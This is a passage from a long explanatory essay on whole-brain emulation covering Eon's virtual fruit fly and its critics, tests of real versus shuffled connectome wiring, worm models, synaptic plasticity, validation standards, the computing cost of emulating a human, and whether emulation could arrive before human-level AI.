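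Lappalainen and colleagues tested the general idea on artificial networks whose true workings they knew. When 10% of possible connections existed, a model given the wiring but not the connection strengths reproduced the original network's activity with a correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even a noisy measurement of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 at every density tested. These results are encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected, but they also show how valuable it would be to measure synaptic strength directly.

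Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that the circuit they modelled detects motion before they could train the model. This is a problem for whole-brain emulation, whose attraction is that it doesn't require knowing what each part of the brain is for. Nobody could list the tasks needed to train a model of a human brain in this way.

### Eon's virtual fly

The virtual fly in the March 2026 video combined both models with a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) explains where the parts came from.

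| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | The fly connectome |
| Behaviour of each neuron | Shiu and colleagues' equation |
| Visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained network |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links from brain to body | A few neurons chosen by Eon, with the strength of their effects set by hand |
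| Nerve cord | Left out |

The simulation runs in 15-millisecond steps. When virtual dust lands on the antennae or a leg touches sugar, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, including two for steering, one for forward speed and MN9 for feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 such descending neurons. They send signals to about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, which control the movement of the six legs. In Eon's fly, the trained controllers move the legs instead.

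In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The figure appears to come from Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions, which involved no virtual body and no walking. Andregg acknowledged that the model had no plasticity and could not form long-term memories. Two days later the company also conceded that the glowing visual activity in the video is "decorative" and barely affects behaviour, that the model omits hunger and arousal, and that the work does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

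The Carboncopies Foundation's main complaint is that a body with ready-made walking routines hides the brain model's mistakes. A simple virtual world can hide them too. The foundation argues that this one may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment, so the model never has to make a real choice. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published soon afterwards, points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown their virtual fly doing something similar without any connectome.

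Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and the company ignored him. Hayworth has said publicly that the field still lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that a genuine fly upload is probably years or decades away.

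Andregg answered critics that uploading comes in levels. But by that standard, as noted in the essay, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body. Joining the published parts into one loop was useful engineering, but the video adds almost no evidence beyond the 2024 experiments about how well a connectome reproduces a fly.

### Whether the real wiring matters

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the team then trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked realistically. If a worm's connectome can drive a fly's legs, walking is weak evidence that a simulated fly connectome is working as it should.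 Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual-system study, suspected that almost any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might have produced a walking fly.

Shiu and colleagues shuffled their model's connection strengths to test whether its behaviour depended on the real wiring. With the real wiring, sugar activated MN9 in every run, but with shuffled strengths it did so in only 1 run of 100. Other groups have since compared real and shuffled wiring in networks trained to do tasks, with mixed results. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) kept the male fly's pattern of connections but learned all the strengths afresh. The network got 93% of unseen addition problems right, against 68% for rewired versions in which each neuron kept the same number of connections. In *Structure alone supports efficient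 visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) found that the real connectome recognised shapes and compared numbers of dots better than shuffled versions with similar lengths of wiring, but worse than versions rewired without regard to distance. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the whole connectome to control a simulated fly's body and got stable movement. These experiments suggest that fly wiring is a good design for a neural network, but they are weaker evidence that such a network works as the fly's brain does, because training replaced its synaptic strengths.

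The comparisons also have a hidden bias, which Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, set out to measure. A connectome leaves out how excitable the cells are and how fast their synapses change. If a modeller adjusts those values until the real wiring works and then gives the same values to the shuffled wiring, the shuffled version starts at a disadvantage. Liu therefore compared real and shuffled wiring in three ways:

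- **Shared tuning:** choose values that make the real wiring work, and use them for the shuffled wiring too.
- **Separate tuning:** find the best values for each wiring on its own.
- **Realistic tuning:** find the best values for each wiring, but only among those that measurements of real flies allow.

Liu applied these tests to the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, and to its internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. The table gives the real wiring's score minus the shuffled wiring's score, where a perfect score is 1.

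| Claim | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Realistic tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dopamine signals for reward and punishment apart improves learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The compass needs its real wiring to remember a heading | +0.72 | At least +0.59 | No measurements to set limits |
| The real output wiring of the mushroom body's main cells improves learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

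The dopamine claim held up in every test, and the compass claim held up in both tests that Liu could apply to it. The claim about output wiring reversed depending on what share of the cells that respond to a smell belong to a type called α′β′. The real wiring did better only when the share was below about 15%, and the shuffled wiring did better above about 22%. Brain imaging of real flies shows a share of about 44%. Near that share, the model with real wiring learned properly in only 1 of 120 settings. Real flies with this wiring learn smells well, so the model must be missing something, and tuning it until it worked had hidden the problem.

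Liu also rotated the wiring of Lappalainen's visual network by 180 degrees. The rotated wiring should be almost as good as the original, and Liu calculated that its error could come within a median of 0.07 of the original's. With shared tuning, however, it did worse in all 50 trained networks than wiring whose spatial pattern Liu had scrambled, so the procedure ranked a nearly equivalent circuit below a damaged one.

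Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test is open to the same criticism, because they set the strength of a synapse using the real wiring and did not reset it for the shuffled versions. This does not weaken their experiments on live flies, which are much stronger evidence. Liu's study is also limited, because it used simplified circuits and had measurements to constrain only one quantity in one of them. Liu found the reversal by exploring the data, then confirmed it on fresh samples with predictions written down beforehand.

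Small inaccuracies in the wiring can matter as much as missing physiology. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, trained networks on compass wiring from four flies. Each network held a remembered heading to within about 1 degree, but changing every connection strength by just 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. A network trained on one fly's wiring failed almost completely on another's. Some of this fragility comes from the training method, since adding noise during training made the networks sturdier but less precise. Recordings show that a living fly's compass drifts only gradually in the dark.

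Their other finding is more troubling for uploading. Using a different program to find the synapses in the same fly changed the measured wiring by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies. An upload is supposed to resemble its source more than it resembles anyone else, but for this circuit at least, a change of software can obscure most of the difference between two individuals.

### Why the worm remains unsolved

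The worm *C. elegans* should be relatively easy to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and its connectome was mapped decades ago. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal cell by cell and has built detailed software models of its body and nervous system. In 2014 one of its founders put a simplified version of the connectome into a Lego robot, which backed away when it met an obstacle. Some people called the robot an uploaded worm, and others made similar claims about Eon's fly in 2026.

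The more sophisticated BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, represents 136 of the worm's neurons, divides each into many compartments, and places them in a soft virtual body that swims in a zigzag towards food. The team adjusted the model so that its neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings from real worms. The match is an achievement, but it covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour. It also partly reflects the fitting, since many different sets of connection strengths could produce similar patterns.

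The worm is harder to model than its size suggests. Most of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so the fly equation does not suit them. Many also communicate through neuropeptides that travel outside the synapses, and the wiring diagram does not show these routes. Shiu and colleagues cite worm experiments in which researchers tracked how activity spread from cell to cell and found that the wiring predicted it poorly.

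Errors in individual neurons may also matter more when modelling a small brain. If a worm has only one or two cells for a job, a model that gets one of them wrong will fail at that job. In a brain with thousands of similar cells, such errors can average out. A commenter on the essay about Eon's fly made this argument in favour of simplified models of large brains. It is plausible, but it works only for errors that differ randomly from cell to cell. A mistake in how every neuron responds to dopamine would not average out.

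The underlying problem is a shortage of measurements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, compares existing recordings of the worm and the fly to a few minutes of blurry black-and-white footage covering barely one percent of the scene. It identifies better experimental data as the field's main need, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Passive recording may not be enough. Two neurons can be active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and researchers can tell which only by interfering with one of them. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to plan such experiments in flies, to map how strongly each neuron affects the others.

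### Synapses that change

A model with fixed synapses cannot learn anything lasting. In the fly equation, the weight w never changes. Once input stops, an isolated neuron's voltage returns almost to its resting value within about a tenth of a second. Neurons connected in loops can keep one another firing, which is how the compass holds a heading, but when that activity stops, the model keeps no record of what happened. After a thousand pairings of a smell with sugar, the model would respond to the smell as it did at the start, apart from random variation.

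Adding plasticity means giving the model a rule for changing w. In Liu's mushroom body model, the synapse between a cell that responds to a smell and the neuron it connects to weakens when the cell is active and dopamine reaches that neuron. Reward and punishment release dopamine in different places, so the fly learns to approach some smells and avoid others. Nobody has measured the rate this rule needs, so Liu tried values from 0.1 to 0.9.

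A scan of a dead brain cannot supply the rates at which synapses change. A synapse's size is a clue to its present strength but indicates little about how it would change next. To measure that, experimenters usually put electrodes into two connected living cells, make them fire in a chosen order, and check over the following minutes or hours whether the connection has grown stronger. They must repeat the experiment with different timings, cell types and levels of neuromodulators. A rule that holds in a tissue slice may not hold in an awake animal. Other changes, such as the growth of new synapses, take days. For a human emulation, researchers would have to hope that synapses of the same type follow the same rule in everyone, so that they could measure the rules in donated tissue and apply them to the person's scan.

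Errors in these rules might not show at first. An emulated person could wake with the right memories and become somebody else over several months. If their synapses grew by 0.1% a day more than they should, the excess would be about 1% after ten days, the amount that upset Yad and Nabila's compass networks, and about 44% after a year. Real brains have ways of bringing overall activity back to normal, and an emulation that copied them might hold steady, but the modellers would have to get those right as well.

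Mistakes in emulating neuromodulation could change a person's character more directly. Some people who take drugs that mimic dopamine for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively, and often stop when doctors reduce the dose. They still remember who they are, and the layout of their brains is much the same. An emulation that handled dopamine slightly wrongly might pass every memory test but want different things than the person it was copied from.

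How likely this is depends on how well brains tolerate systematic errors. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a tiny dose of LSD, acting in the same way across the whole brain, transforms a person's experience. The first commenter replied that LSD also has large effects on a few neurons in a dish, so comparing the model with a small piece of tissue would reveal such an error before anyone ran a whole brain. That seems right for errors that modellers think to look for. The comparison offers less protection against errors that appear only in states such as fear or exhaustion, which are hard to reproduce in a dish.

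### What would count as a validated emulation

Researchers should test an emulation of a small animal long before anyone tries to emulate a human. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that these tests should measure how closely the model corresponds to the animal, not how well it performs. An AI system can solve a maze by any method and count as a success, but an emulation succeeds only if its neurons fire in the patterns and rhythms that the animal's would, even when the animal is doing nothing. The Foundation would ask whether the model has the animal's internal compass, whether its behaviour shifts between internal states as the animal's does, and whether it holds one individual's memories.

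The *At a glance* summary compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they represent connections well but have had little testing against behaviour. Shiu and colleagues have gone furthest in one respect, by changing the activity of particular neurons in both the model and live flies and comparing the results. A convincing emulation would need to pass such tests across the whole brain, in experiments its builders had not seen while adjusting it.

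The model would also have to outperform fair controls. Liu's results imply that shuffled wiring should receive as much tuning as the real wiring, with both kept within limits set by measurement, and that the real wiring should still work within those limits. Yad and Nabila recommend testing models on several reconstructions of the same circuit, to see whether a result depends on the software that found the synapses. If the model has a virtual body, a random network and a simple script should each be tested controlling the same body, to show how much of the behaviour comes from the body.

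An animal does not respond identically twice, so a reasonable standard would be for the model's responses to differ from the animal's by no more than the animal's own responses vary. This is in line with Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for noise. The model should also stay within that margin when it runs for days, since faults in plasticity take time to appear.

None of this would show that researchers had copied a particular animal, as uploading requires. They could test that by checking whether an emulation retains something the animal learned. Worms that have eaten harmful bacteria, for example, learn to avoid the smell of those bacteria. Researchers could train some worms this way and not others, preserve and scan them all, and give the scans to modellers who did not know which worms had been trained. If only the emulations of trained worms avoided the smell, the scan and the model together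 would have reproduced a memory. Nobody has yet done this with any animal.

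## The computing power an emulated human brain would need

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain differ enormously, mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail the emulation would need. They are usually given in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that was the world's fastest when it opened in 2024, can reach about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

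### Counting the operations

Modellers can estimate the computing power needed to emulate a human brain by multiplying its number of synapses by the number of times each is updated per second and the number of operations in each update. The brain's 86 billion neurons have roughly 2,000 synapses each, or about 170 trillion in all. Detailed models usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the computer updates every synapse 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. That makes 1.7 × 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring one or more operations.

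Zanichelli and colleagues consider two versions of an emulated human brain. The simple one uses point neurons like those in the fly model, and the effect of each spike that reaches a synapse rises and fades on a fixed curve. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels that open and close. In this version, synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with repeated use. Neither version includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting memories.

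| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per synapse update | At least 2 | 8 |
| All synapses (FLOP/s) | At least 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| All neurons (FLOP/s) | Up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The figure of 2 is a minimum, with one operation to make a synapse's effect decay and one to add that effect to the neuron's total. The figures for the complex version come from data published with the survey. In both versions, synapses account for nearly all the computation.

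The fly model avoids most of this work by keeping one running total of input for each neuron instead of a separate value for each synapse, so a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. If human neurons fired once a second on average, this method would need less than 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a thousandth as much as tracking each synapse separately. But it works only if the input from all of a neuron's synapses fades at the same rate and recent use doesn't change their strength, which is not true of real synapses.

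Sandberg and Bostrom made the same kind of calculation in 2008 for most of their levels of detail.

| Level | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 10,000 petabytes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100,000 petabytes |
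| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 million petabytes |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 billion petabytes |

The roadmap's inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total, and its inputs for level 5 do not match the printed total either. The newer figures for both versions are close to the corrected level 4 total. The figure for the five-compartment model is far below the level 5 total because the roadmap assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds per neuron.

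The roadmap's cost forecast was too optimistic. Under that forecast, a $1 million supercomputer would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019. Supercomputers of that speed arrived in the 2020s and typically cost about $600 million.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's current state from memory. Fetching 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes every second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory and perform about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. The five-compartment model would therefore need about 209,000 H100s for the arithmetic but about 9 million to read the synapses' states fast enough.

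AI companies quote much higher speeds for the H100, but those come from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers. Brain models cannot use these circuits well, because each neuron connects to only a tiny, scattered fraction of the others. This weakens Zanichelli and colleagues' suggestion that a human emulation is within reach of clusters like xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 H100s. They give its theoretical speed as 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Without those circuits, and with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but double the speed, it would reach about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is slightly less than the model needs, even if no chip ever had to wait for data.

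As chips get faster, they spend more time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has grown about threefold, memory speed 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call the growing gap between processing speed and data transfer speed the memory wall.

Programmers can avoid most of the traffic with event-driven simulation. A synapse changes predictably between spikes, so the computer can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate how far the synapse has faded. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but a synapse that receives one spike a second needs only one update a second instead of 10,000, which cuts synaptic arithmetic about 800-fold. The computer must still update every neuron at every step, so the total falls only to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

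Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the computer must store every synapse whether or not it is active. Hala Point, which Intel built from chips designed for event-driven work, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines could hold a human brain's neurons, but it would take more than 1,300 to hold its synapses.

### How many chips per emulated person

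A 2026 estimate is that each emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central figure of 20,000. It starts from the five-compartment model, uses event-driven simulation and adds long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the data stored for each synapse and brings the total to 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that data would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips, and most of the estimate's range is therefore too low.

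Part of the difference comes from storing most values as 16-bit numbers. That reduces the storage needed from 5 petabytes to about 3.5, or 44,000 chips, rounded down to 40,000 in the estimate. If the values that control plasticity need full precision, the total is closer to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips.

The lower figures depend on deleting synapses. Many synapses are weak, and removing the weakest 50 to 90% might shrink the data to 1 to 2 petabytes, which would fill 12,500 to 25,000 chips. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. It would be especially risky when emulating a particular person, because weak synapses might hold some of that person's memories.

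The estimate also depends on how often neurons fire. If they fire once a second, and each spike that reaches a synapse requires 64 bytes of memory traffic, simulating the synapses would require about 11 million gigabytes of traffic a second. Chips usually reach only 10 to 30% of their top memory speed when data are scattered, so the simulation would need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. At three spikes a second it would need up to 109,000, and memory speed could again become the limit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, so three is not an extreme assumption.

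With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, simulating the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 230,000 H100s even with 16-bit numbers.

If five compartments and low firing rates are enough, 40,000 to 60,000 H100s is a more defensible figure for a model that keeps all its synapses. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 10,000 to 17,000 of these chips could hold the same 3 to 5 petabytes. These figures cover only running the emulation. Fitting it to data beforehand could also take a great deal of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

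### The price of an hour

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips, emulating one person at normal human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if run continuously. With 37,500 to 62,500 chips, it would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour, far more than almost anyone earns.

Chip supply would also limit the number of emulated people. The AI 2027 forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulated person needed 50,000 H100s, the whole stock could run about 800 of them.

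### How fast an emulated person could run

A computer must finish one step of a simulation before it can start the next, which limits how fast an emulated mind can run. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running at human speed has 100 microseconds to compute each step, and one running N times faster has 100/N microseconds. People often imagine emulated minds thinking thousands of times faster than living ones, which would leave less than 0.1 microseconds per step.

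If 20,000 chips shared the work, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons. Updating them takes about 1.5 billion operations per step, or 11 microseconds on an H100 using 16-bit numbers. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for the synapses and messages between chips. At ten times human speed, each step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons alone. The 2026 estimate therefore gives about five times human speed as the practical limit. At that speed, an hour of the emulated person's experience would cost a fifth as much as at human speed, or $8,000 on the central figure.

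This limit applies to one design. Spreading the neurons over more chips would cost more but leave each chip with less to do. Messages are harder to speed up. On LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, a message takes just over a microsecond to make one network hop, which is as long as a whole simulation step at 100 times human speed.

A spike takes time to travel along an axon. In a 2026 simulation on LineShine, the average delay was about 76 time steps, so most messages did not have to arrive by the next step. Engineers could take advantage of these delays by placing neurons with very short connections on the same chip. An emulation might then run more than five times faster than a biological brain, but nobody has run one anywhere near human speed.

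### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many. Wenlian Lu and colleagues described theirs in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) and reported its speed in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported a 2026 run on LineShine that has more synapses than any of the others. A model of the whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, is much smaller but more detailed. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how researchers could use it to study the spread of seizures.

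| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 388 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
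| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

Lu's model ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. At the higher firing rate, simulating one day would take about four months. The model ran on chips with a total of 224 terabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the five-compartment model would need.

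The mouse simulation used most of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than a real brain. If the computing power needed grew in proportion to the number of synapses, a human brain modelled in the same way would need about 200,000 Fugakus to run at the speed of a real one. Better software might reduce that figure a lot, since the mouse simulation achieved less than 2% of Fugaku's peak speed. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the researchers, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that their long-term goal was to model whole brains, eventually human ones.

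CerebroSim also ran far below its hardware's peak speed, sustaining 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s out of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or roughly 1%. Simulated neurons send many small messages, averaging 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues bundled messages and used the delays between neurons to send some early, which made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than it was with standard methods.

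Futurism reports that a German team at Jülich plans to simulate 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cerebral cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer.

### Why these runs do not emulate anybody

None of the human-scale models contains a specific person's neural wiring. CerebroSim uses brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the chance that two regions connect, but it assigns the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. It has no plasticity, and Feng and colleagues say that biologists do not yet know enough to add it reliably across a whole brain.

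Feng and colleagues also reduced memory use by having the software generate the same random synapses from a seed number whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. The method would not work for emulating a real person's brain, because no seed number could regenerate synapses that result from a lifetime of experience.

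There is more reason to think Lu's model resembles a particular person, because the team tuned it to match brain scans taken while a person did a visual task. The model's predicted scan signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex. But each point in the scans covered a cube 3 millimetres wide, which in human cortex holds roughly 400,000 neurons. Many different wirings could produce the same average signal, so the match gives little evidence about which neurons connect to which, and none about what the person remembers.

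These runs are useful engineering tests because they show that a computer can hold and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain. A model of a particular person, however, would have to store measured values for every synapse instead of inventing them.

### Cheaper models trained on an emulation

An owner who could not afford to keep an emulation running might use it to train a smaller AI model, a process called distillation. The smaller model would learn to produce the same outputs without calculating what every synapse does.

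In 2020, the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. About 15 H100 GPUs could supply that for $30 an hour. But his estimate is for general human ability, and copying one person's memories and habits might take much more.

The distilled model would also be a simulation, not an emulation. If its developers trained it only on what the emulated person said and did, it would have the same weakness as the diary model. Recording activity inside the emulation would give them much more information, which they could use to train a separate small model to stand in for each brain region.

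Copying how someone reacts over a few seconds is probably the easiest part. Copying how their beliefs and character change over years is much harder, because the developers might have to run the full emulation for years to collect examples. At $40,000 an hour and normal human speed, ten years would cost about $3.5 billion. Any mistakes in the emulation's plasticity would also pass into the cheaper model, and the developers would have no living original to compare it with.

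## Whether emulation could arrive before other human-level AI

Engineers could build a machine with human-level ability by copying a brain or by training an AI system to do what people do. Some people who worry about AI have hoped that emulation would come first, because they expect a copied person to be safer than a designed mind. By December 2026, AI was so far ahead that only a long halt to its development could plausibly let emulation arrive first.

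### When a human emulation might arrive

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap mainly estimated when powerful enough computers would be available, and its forecast of their cost proved too optimistic. If level 5 emulation, which includes the currents and voltages in parts of each cell, was detailed enough, they expected human emulation to be possible before mid-century and emulation of small mammals one or two decades earlier. They also assumed that scanning and neuroscience would be ready in time.

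Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include those steps as well. In this model, emulation arrives when affordable hardware, a way to scan a whole brain and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan all exist. A program drew random values for each of them, noted the latest of the three dates and repeated the process 100,000 times. Sandberg chose these ranges:

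- **Detail needed:** centred near level 5 and usually within one level of it.
- **Budget for the computer:** $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely.
- **Computing power per dollar:** curves fitted to past data, which keep rising for a while and then level off.
- **Scanning:** serious work starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take ten.
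- **Neuroscience:** work starts at the same time as scanning, but its length is much less certain, with a spread of 30 years.

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical data on computing power, one from Koh and Magee and the other from Nordhaus.

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
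| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Last technology to arrive | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |

The median dates are only five years apart, but they exclude scenarios that never produce an emulation. Including those scenarios moves the first median from 2064 to roughly 2070. With Nordhaus's data, more than half of the scenarios fail, so there is no overall median. Sandberg asked readers to treat the predictions with great caution, since they mostly combine the modeller's own guesses. The model also sets no budget limit for scanning and assumes that the neuroscience problem has a solution.

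Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, gave newer estimates in the essay for Asimov Press, based on technological trends and talks with more than 50 researchers. Schons thinks scientists could build an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The first human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

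Even the mouse date looks early. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and 10,000 times the volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect mapping a whole mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, so modellers would lack a complete wiring diagram for most of the 2030s. Schons's human date also looks early, since emulation arrives later than that in at least three-quarters of the successful scenarios in Sandberg's main run.

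Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic human brain without any particular person's memories, rather than an upload, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains to get enough. A copy of an individual would come later still.

### How far AI had come by December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published two reports on AI capabilities in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that this length was doubling every four months, and its update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models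 remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The other report looked at whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, its models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's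 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It adds that humans are still central to the work.

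AI therefore does not yet match people at everything, but forecasters expect the remaining gap to close soon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. Even if human-level AI takes another 15 years, it would still arrive before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

### Whether AI would speed up emulation

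If AI arrives first, it might bring emulation sooner. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, considers how quickly researchers could emulate a human once they had general AI, which could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Such a system could trace neurons, correct errors and design experiments in almost no time. Laboratory work would remain, and the memo divides it into three steps.

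| Step | Time | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each round of scanning, modelling and checking takes weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Technicians have to prepare, image and reconstruct the tissue |

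The steps have to happen in order. Testing a mouse emulation is pointless before its neurons have rules to follow, and nobody should destroy a human brain with a method that has failed on mice. Together the steps take 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than a year as more likely.

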